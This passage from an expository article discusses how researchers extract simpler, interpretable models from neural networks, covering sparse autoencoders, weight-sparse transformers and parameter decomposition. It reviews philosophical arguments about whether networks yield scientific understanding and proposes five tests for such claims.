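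Stability may also depend partly on technique. Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs, and reported a score of 0.80 out of 1 for well-chosen autoencoders on a language model. They averaged the similarity of matched features instead of counting close matches, so their figure does not directly contradict the 30%.

### Building networks with simple parts

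Engineers can make a network easier to analyze by training it to have fewer connections. In late 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with similar accuracy.

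The researchers traced some of these circuits completely. In the quotation-mark circuit, one unit detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and attention copies this information to the end of the string. Interventions supported this account by showing that the network needed the circuit to do the task and that the circuit was enough on its own.

At a fixed size, sparser networks predict less accurately, and matching an ordinary network's accuracy takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A readable sparse network shows that a simple circuit can do the task, which is reading 2, but not that an ordinary network contains the same circuit.

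Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network. In the version that Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published in 2025, one writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

W = Σ u_c·v_cᵀ,

where each term reads one direction in the layer's input and writes one direction in its output. Training adjusts the terms so that, for any given input, one can shrink most of them by random amounts without changing the network's output. The few terms that one cannot shrink are the parts that matter for that input.

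Because the terms add up to the original weights, using all of them loses almost no accuracy. Errors appear only when a researcher keeps a few terms and discards the rest. The method recovered the known parts of several toy networks, and Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs later applied it to GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where they found terms for concepts such as golf and basketball. These results are still far from a full account of even a small language model. The method has an advantage for reading 4 because it divides up the computation itself instead of the internal states the computation produces.

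### What makes an extraction scientific

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than the model's complexity. Doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. A network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs might rely on grooming or on how people pose, so its accuracy is not evidence for a biological cause.

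Sullivan's view fits the Alzheimer's classifier well, since the classifier is simple and the main doubt is about how clinics handled the blood. But Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that her argument works only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that scientists also need to understand the model to explain why something happens.

Duede is more sceptical about the model's internal parts. A network's inputs and outputs clearly stand for things in the world, but he finds no good general reason to think its hidden units do. One of his examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a compound from its elements. Its developers saw that an early layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table and concluded that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede objects that this conclusion assumes what they needed to show. He also points out that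 retraining a network, even on the same data, can change what every unit responds to. In his view, a network is at most a highly idealized model, like a simulation that reproduces the flow of a liquid with particles that move only along a grid.

His argument concerns what scientists may assume before they examine a network, so evidence from a particular network, such as the interventions on electric charge in protein-folding models, can still overcome it. His point about retraining is still a good reason to distrust a finding from a single network.

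Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2021 that there is a trade-off between prediction and understanding. She compared older, simpler models of the brain's motor and visual areas with neural networks, which predict better but are harder to reason about. She argued that a model can help people understand because it leaves out or distorts details that accurate prediction requires. Weight-sparse transformers support her view, since making them easier to interpret reduces their capability. The compact models of V4 neurons lost almost no accuracy, which is evidence against her view as a general rule.

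Even a short formula may not provide understanding. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) lists 16 works on finding equations from data. All 16 treat short equations as interpretable, and only two also consider the physical mechanism. Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is a measured component of a model derived that way.

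They imagine an engineer who fits a formula for how far a beam bends, u, under a force F:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F².

With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0.1, the formula predicts that the beam bends further as F rises to 10, and then less. An engineer recognizes the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as stiffening, and knows not to trust the formula beyond the peak. If F were hours of study and u a test score, the formula would be just as short, but nobody could say what mechanism its terms describe. The engineer understood the formula because of what they already knew. A long formula for the energy stored in a stretched material can be easier to interpret than the short one for test scores, because its place in the theory is clear.

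By this definition, Kepler's laws were not interpretable until Newton derived them about 70 years later, and a new basic principle is never interpretable when someone first finds it. Rowan and Doostan accept this consequence, which makes their definition better suited to routine science than to the discoveries that Pion-Tonachini and colleagues hoped for. But Rowan and Doostan still see a use for short formulas, because a later theory is much more likely to yield a short formula than to yield a neural network. Like Kepler's laws before Newton, the dark matter formula predicts well, but nobody has derived it.

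*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* takes a position between the sceptics and the enthusiasts. It counts a system as understanding something if the system's internal model follows real regularities, has a stable connection to its subject and supports reliable predictions. Many networks meet this standard, but their understanding is usually fractured. Their internal variables don't match the natural ones, and they rely on many rules that each work in a limited range of cases. Training easily produces such collections of rules, and once the error is low, there is little pressure to replace them with something more unified.

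This account fits the street maps, the rules of thumb for arithmetic and the paired motifs in ESM-2. It is hard to refute because it also allows for networks with unified understanding. But it does imply that pressure towards simpler solutions should make networks more unified. Some evidence supports this, since the rotation method in modular addition and the nuclear network's helix both depended on weight decay.

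### Five tests

These results suggest five tests for a claim that someone has extracted a simpler model from a network:

1. Stability: train the extraction method again from a different random start, and if possible the network too. The same finding should reappear.
2. Null comparison: apply the method to a network with random or shuffled weights. The finding should disappear or become much weaker.
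3. Intervention: change the proposed variable inside the network, and separately delete it. The output should change as the explanation predicts, and the network should do worse without the variable.
4. New conditions: use the extracted model to predict cases unlike the training data, and compare it with the network and with a simple model fitted directly to the data.
5. Outside confirmation: check the claim with measurements of the subject itself that played no part in building the model.

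Stability, null comparison and intervention test whether a finding is true of the network, while new conditions and outside confirmation test whether it is true of the world. A hypothesis that appeared in only one training run would still be a discovery if laboratory experiments confirmed it, but it would be poor evidence about what the network had learned.

The evidence for the sparse features of ESM-2 is uneven. There is little reason to think they are stable, because most features in comparable studies of language models did not reappear in a second run. A biologist should therefore retrain the autoencoder before relying on any single feature. As a group, the features did well in the null comparison, which used shuffled weights. Interventions have confirmed only a few of them, such as the one for regularly spaced glycines.

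One could test whether a feature holds under new conditions by checking whether it still marks the right sites in artificial proteins with no natural relatives. Independent evidence confirms the missing Nudix label but not the proposed binding sites, which would need a binding experiment on the proteins themselves.
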